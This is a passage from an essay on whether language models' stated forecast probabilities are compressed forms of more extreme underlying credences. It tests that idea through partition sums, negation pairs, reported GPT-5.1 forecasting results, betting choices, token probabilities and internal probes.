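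A simpler version of this test is to ask the model what share of its own 70% forecasts come true. A sincere forecaster must expect 70%, even without feedback, because the expected frequency is the average of its probabilities. An answer of 80% would mean that the model's stated probabilities conflict with its other beliefs. However, the model may only be repeating the conclusion of papers on extremizing in its training data, without connecting it to its own forecasts.

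### Probabilities that should add up

If exactly one of several options must happen, their probabilities should add up to 100%. Compressing each probability toward 50% preserves this total for two options but not for three or more, regardless of which option happens. The table shows what happens when a model multiplies the log odds of its credences by 1/√3.

| Credences | Stated probabilities | Sum |
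|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30% | 62%, 38% | 100% |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 62%, 31%, 22% | 115% |
| Five options at 20% | Five options at 31% | 155% |

With three or more options, compressed probabilities always add up to more than 100%. If every credence is below 50%, compression raises each one. If one option is at 50% or above, compression lowers it by exactly as much as it would raise the other options combined into one, and splitting them up raises their total further. Extremizing by √3 brings every sum back to 100%.

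If stated probabilities are compressed, those for an event and its opposite should add up to 100% on average, while those for three or more options should add up to more. A lean toward Yes pushes both totals above 100%, so the pairs distinguish the two explanations. The test requires asking the model about each option separately, because a model that sees all the options together can choose numbers that add up to 100%.

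*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tests whether GPT-5.1's probabilities for related questions are consistent. For nearly all of the 1,587 test questions, the researchers had another language model write a question about the opposite outcome. For 369 questions, they also had a usable *partition*, a set of at least three options of which exactly one must happen. GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately. The negation error is the average squared difference between the sum of a pair's probabilities and 1, and the partition error is the same measure for partitions.

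| Forecasts | Negation error | Partition error |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.047 | 0.224 |
| Single run, extremized by √3 | 0.076 | 0.213 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.011 | 0.176 |
| Estimate for unlimited runs | 0.007 | 0.171 |

The last row is an extrapolation that assumes the runs are independent, so averaging n of them divides the error due to noise by n. By this estimate, noise accounts for about 85% of the negation error but only a quarter of the partition error.

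Extremizing increased the negation error by 61%. Most of this increase is mechanical, and it would have happened whether or not the model compressed its reports, so it is not strong evidence against compression. If a model gives 55% to an event and 55% to its opposite, the sum is 110%. Extremizing by √3 turns both into 58.6%, for a sum of 117%. Near 50%, the rule multiplies any gap by about 1.73, which triples its square. Near 0% and 100% it shrinks gaps, so the overall increase is smaller. Because the rule is symmetric, it can't repair inconsistent pairs, though pairs that sum to 100% still do after extremizing. The increase therefore shows that many pairs were inconsistent in the middle of the scale, where extremizing magnifies noise.

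Extremizing reduced the partition error, as expected if the stated probabilities are compressed, but only by 4.9%. If compression by 1/√3 had caused the systematic part of the error, extremizing should have removed most of that part and left mainly noise. Even if the noise grew by 61%, as the negation error did, the total would have fallen to about 0.085, a drop of roughly 60%. This calculation is rough, because extremizing a noisy forecast doesn't exactly recover the credence. But the approximation can't explain a gap as large as that between 60% and 5%, so compression of that strength can't be the main cause of the partition error.

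Extremizing also lowers sums that were already correct, so a small fall in the partition error may only mean that the rule reduced the error for sets with high sums slightly more than it increased the error for the others.

The sums seem to be too high on average, though the paper doesn't report whether they tend to fall above or below 1. One of its tests multiplied every forecast by the same constant below 1, which cut the partition error to 0.179. Shrinking can reduce the squared error even if the sums average exactly 1, because it lowers large sums by more than small ones, but then even the best constant would have left an error of 0.183. The actual error was lower, so the average sum must have been above 1, by at least 0.014 and probably by more, because the researchers didn't choose the constant to minimize this error.

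The pattern is clearest on the dataset questions, which ask about things like stock prices. On these questions, the totals for pairs typically missed 100% by 13 percentage points, and the totals for larger sets missed it by 57. On market questions, the gaps were 28 and 35 points. A model with compressed reports would produce this pattern, in which pairs nearly add up to 100% and larger sets don't.

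A model would also state probabilities that sum to more than 1 if it judged each option separately and overestimated each one. Tversky and Koehler showed in 1994 that people assign more total probability to a possibility when they judge its parts separately. Similarly, a model asked whether a share price will end up between $100 and $105 may find reasons why it could, without thinking hard about the other ranges. If it did the same for each range, its beliefs would conflict, and the stated probabilities could not be a compressed form of a coherent set of credences.

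The researchers gave GPT-5.1 its initial forecasts for each group of questions, told it which ones had to add up, and asked for its best joint judgment. The new forecasts were consistent, but their Brier score was 0.158, worse than the original 0.152. Moving the original forecasts by the smallest amount that made them consistent gave 0.147. If GPT-5.1 had coherent credences that its separate answers distorted, we might expect asking for them directly to help. However, the model no longer had the news it had found when making the original forecasts, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

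A better test would use average signed sums instead of squared errors, and several runs per question to remove noise. The analyst would fit one extremizing factor that makes the partitions sum to 100% and another that gives the best Brier score. If compression is the only problem, the two factors should match, and the same factor should work for sets of three options and sets of ten. Sums close to 100% before extremizing would count heavily against symmetric compression. Matching factors would support it but wouldn't prove that the model has undistorted credences, because a model whose beliefs were themselves compressed would give the same results.

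### Bets

The traditional way to measure a belief without asking for a number is to offer a bet. Suppose a ticket costs $75 and pays $100 if an event happens. A forecaster with a credence of 81% expects to gain $6 by buying it, while one with a credence of 70% expects to lose $5. If a model states 70% but buys tickets at every price up to $81, its choices suggest a hidden credence of 81%.

With a plain bet, a cautious person might refuse a ticket worth slightly more than its price. Comparing two gambles with the same prize avoids this problem. The model chooses between winning $100 if the event happens and winning $100 with 75% probability in a random draw. Its attitude to risk shouldn't matter, so it should pick whichever it considers more likely. Repeating the choice with different probabilities for the draw finds the point at which the model switches.

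A language model that has already written "70%" can work out from that number that the 75% draw is the better choice, so its answer would only repeat the stated probability. The researcher therefore needs to offer the gamble in a fresh run, before the model writes any probability, and check that its written reasoning doesn't settle on one first. Because the choice and the stated probability then come from different runs, they may differ through noise alone, and a fair comparison needs many runs of both.

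If the switching point averaged 81% while the stated probabilities averaged 70%, that would be much better evidence for compression than any Brier score. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the model might treat gambles differently from forecasts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* doesn't include bets, so it can't show whether GPT-5.1 would act on more extreme probabilities than it writes.

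### Token probabilities

A language model produces text in small units called *tokens*, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. A researcher with access to these probabilities can ask the model "Will this happen?" and divide the probability of "Yes" as the next word by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". This gives a number between 0 and 1 that the model never writes down.

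The token probability of "Yes" measures how likely the model is to output that answer, which can differ from its credence. A model that always gives its best guess would answer "Yes" almost every time when its credence is 70%, so its token probability might be 99%. A model that imitates internet text would give "Yes" a probability that reflects how often people write it. A token probability more extreme than the stated probability is therefore weak evidence of a hidden credence.

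Training can turn the token probability into a forecast. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* takes its final forecasts this way from a small trained model, Qwen3.6, and they had a Brier score of 0.138. GPT-5.1, which was given the same material but wrote its forecasts as numbers, scored 0.143, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). This compares two different models, one of them specially trained, so it doesn't show that token probabilities contain information about a model's beliefs that is missing from its written numbers. The researchers couldn't read GPT-5.1's forecasts from its tokens because users can't access the necessary values. The test is therefore impossible for some of the models that bot makers most want to understand.

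The token probabilities of the written number itself are easier to interpret. If a model would write "70" with probability 40%, "75" with probability 35% and "65" with probability 25%, a bot draws its samples from this distribution. The mean is 70.5%, which averaging enough samples would also give.

### Internal probes

A *probe* is a simple statistical model, often linear, that predicts something from a neural network's internal activity. A researcher could record this activity in a language model just before it writes a forecast and train a probe on it to estimate the probability of the event.

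Training a probe on a model's internal activity to predict outcomes can't test the compression hypothesis. Suppose the activity encodes only the model's stated probability of 70%, and events given that probability happen 81% of the time. The probe will learn to output 81%. This is the same correction Platt scaling makes, applied to internal activity instead of the stated probability, so the output reflects how often the events happen rather than what the model believes.

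One way around this is to train the probe on questions where the correct credence isn't in dispute. A researcher could describe bags with known mixtures of chips, train the probe to read off the probability of drawing a red one, and then apply it unchanged to forecasts about elections and share prices. If the probe gave 81% on questions where the model wrote 70%, it couldn't have learned the difference from the outcomes of forecasts. But this method assumes that the model represents uncertainty about an election in the same way as uncertainty about a bag of chips, which may not hold.

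Changing the model's internal activity would be a stronger test than reading it with a probe. If raising the quantity that the probe measures made the model both write higher probabilities and accept more expensive bets, that quantity would be functioning at least partly as a credence. If only the written probabilities changed, the quantity would be better described as part of how the model reports probabilities.

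Compression preserves the order of forecasts, so if an underlying credence differed from the stated probabilities only through compression, both would rank events the same way. A probe that ranked new events better than the stated probabilities do would therefore show that the model has information it doesn't use in its forecasts and that no extremizing rule could recover.

### What a stated probability might be

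The case for a hidden credence would be strong if bets, probes and partition sums all gave the same number, and that number were more extreme than the stated probability. The most direct sign so far is o3's small hedge on the swimming record, but the model may have been revising its belief to allow for surprises.

Another possibility is that the stated probability is the credence. This is more plausible in a language model than in a person, because the model's earlier text becomes part of its input. Once it has written 70%, later steps can use that number to decide whether to search for more news, buy a contract or recommend a plan. If 70% guides all those choices, it does what we expect a belief to do. The model would then be underconfident in the ordinary sense, and the extremized forecast of 81% would be the bot maker's, not the model's. This reading also assumes less than the others,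 because it doesn't need a second number that nobody has measured. It would be wrong if the model's choices in fresh runs consistently matched a different probability.

The model may also have no determinate credence. Du Charme quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey's remark that measuring beliefs is "almost certainly an ambiguous process" whose answer depends on the method. GPT-5.1's forecasts fit this description. In single runs, the sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically differed from 100% by 22 percentage points, so asking whether the event will happen can give quite a different credence from asking whether it will not.

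Averaging over many runs removes most of that disagreement, which suggests that a credence might belong to the model's whole distribution of answers rather than to any one answer. But averaging doesn't help much with partitions, where the probabilities should sum to 100%. Even with unlimited runs, the sums would typically miss by 41 points. No set of coherent credences can match those averages, though coherent credences could still have produced them if the reports were distorted in a more complicated way than simple compression.

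A credence can be partly indeterminate. People's answers also change with the response scale, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. A model might reliably prefer a bet on the event to a 60% chance of the same prize, reliably prefer an 85% chance to the bet, and have no stable preference for chances in between. Its credence would then be a range that includes both 70% and 81%.
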